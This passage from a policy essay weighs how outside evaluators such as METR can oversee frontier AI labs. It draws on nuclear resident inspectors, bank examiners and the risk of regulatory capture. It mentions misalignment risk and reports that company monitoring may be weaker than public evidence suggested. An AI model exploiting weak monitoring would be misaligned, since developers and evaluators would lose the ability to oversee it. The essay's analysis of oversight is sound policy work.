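Another METR review, published on October 20, 2026, shows how outsiders can add to a company's own account. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low for its models. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

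Whether good safeguards or limited ability kept the risk low matters for the next model. Good safeguards might still work on a somewhat stronger model, but limited ability offers no such protection because the research aims to remove the limits. METR called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

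METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this and still have to trust METR's judgement of material they cannot see.

The review came out five days after Anthropic announced employee-like access, so it probably shows what METR could learn from more limited access. It is also some evidence against Gyges's view, since a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to publish such criticism. But it is not evidence against his point about authority, because Anthropic was free to continue its research whatever METR concluded.

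### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have far more experience of working inside the companies they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Its regulations require owners to give inspectors free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The Commission's current policy normally limits inspectors to seven years at one site, to reduce the risk that they become too close to the people they inspect.

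Anthropic's arrangement with METR offers similar access, but a resident inspector has a legal right to it. An inspector who finds a serious danger can also report it to an agency that can order the plant to shut down.

The system can still fail. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining still held back the high-pressure water. A Commission task force concluded that inspectors had known about several signs of the leak but had not recognised what they meant or followed them up.

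In late 2001, the Commission's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant by December 31 because they were worried about cracks in this type of reactor, but they then let it run until mid-February. The Commission's inspector general found that a wish to reduce the financial cost to the owner had strongly influenced this decision. A legal power to stop work is useful only if officials are willing to use it despite the financial costs.

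### Examiners inside banks

Amodei draws a comparison with banking, where government examiners work inside the largest US banks year-round. There is good evidence that close supervision can help. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, relied on the fact that supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, even after allowing for size and risk. A bank could therefore get more attention than a similar bank in another district because its local rivals were smaller. Banks that received more attention had less risky loans and more stable results, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

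The study compared matched banks, so unmeasured differences could still explain part of the result. But it suggests that supervision need not slow a company's growth much. AI companies might lose more if evaluators delayed their research while competitors continued.

Close contact can also make supervisors reluctant to challenge a bank. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described a culture in which staff deferred to banks and sought consensus before acting. One employee told him they had seen capture within three weeks on the job. The findings came from interviews, so they don't establish how often deference changed a decision.

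*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) provides a stronger test. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a schedule set by law, which let the researchers compare how two supervisors judged the same bank under the same rules. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, and leniency by state examiners was associated with more bank failures.

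The study found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks. Their leniency had more to do with concern for the local economy and, to some extent, a lack of resources. Banning companies from hiring their evaluators would therefore not be enough to keep evaluators strict. Having separate organisations judge the same question without seeing each other's answers would also help. Anthropic could arrange this, since it already works with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

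Silicon Valley Bank shows what can happen when supervisors find problems but do not force a bank to fix them. A dedicated Federal Reserve team supervised the bank, which had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks. In its own review, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had not ensured that it fixed known problems quickly enough.

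Supervisors began preparing an enforcement action in August 2022 and still had not finished it seven months later, when customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day. Supervision that takes months can be too slow for a danger that develops in hours, and an AI agent could cause harm at least as quickly. An embedded evaluator's findings would offer more protection if each came with a deadline, after which the affected work had to stop until the company fixed the problem.

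### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term here refers to the danger that established companies will write rules that keep out competitors. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) also reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, although Lifland supports several of them.

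The objection has some force. A large company can pay for assessments and evaluators more easily than a small one can, and Anthropic would benefit if the law required procedures the company already follows. A government could also favour one company through its judgements about risk. The AI Futures Project warns that rules based on risk assessments are easier to misuse in this way than limits on computing power that apply equally to everyone.

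Other parts of the plan fit the accusation less well. The wait applies to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so a new company well behind the frontier might never face it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that following the federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite on both points. Congress could reduce the remaining risk by exempting small developers and setting one fixed wait for all frontier companies.

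### Rivals who do not wait

A company that waits alone may lose its lead. By Lifland's estimates, Anthropic's 14-day wait would set it back about two weeks by the time AI fully automates AI research, so a company with a lead of a few months would still be ahead. A wait of 60 to 90 days could set it back two to five months, depending on the milestone, and might erase the lead. This helps explain why Amodei wants a law to impose the longer wait on everyone.

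A law would solve the problem only among American companies. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. If that estimate is right, the United States could wait 60 to 90 days and still be ahead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China.

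Companies could also agree on shared limits. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed using perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity, like the score in autoresearch, measures how well a model predicts text. A shared measure would help companies agree on which models were advanced enough to require a wait. But it could not show whether a company had secretly used a new model in its research.

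Each company would need a way to check that its rivals were waiting. Embedded evaluators could do this by comparing the date training ended with records of how staff and agents later used the model. Amodei calls them the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. For this task, evaluators would need complete records that the company could not alter and permission to tell its rivals if it broke the rule, but they would not have to judge whether a model was safe.
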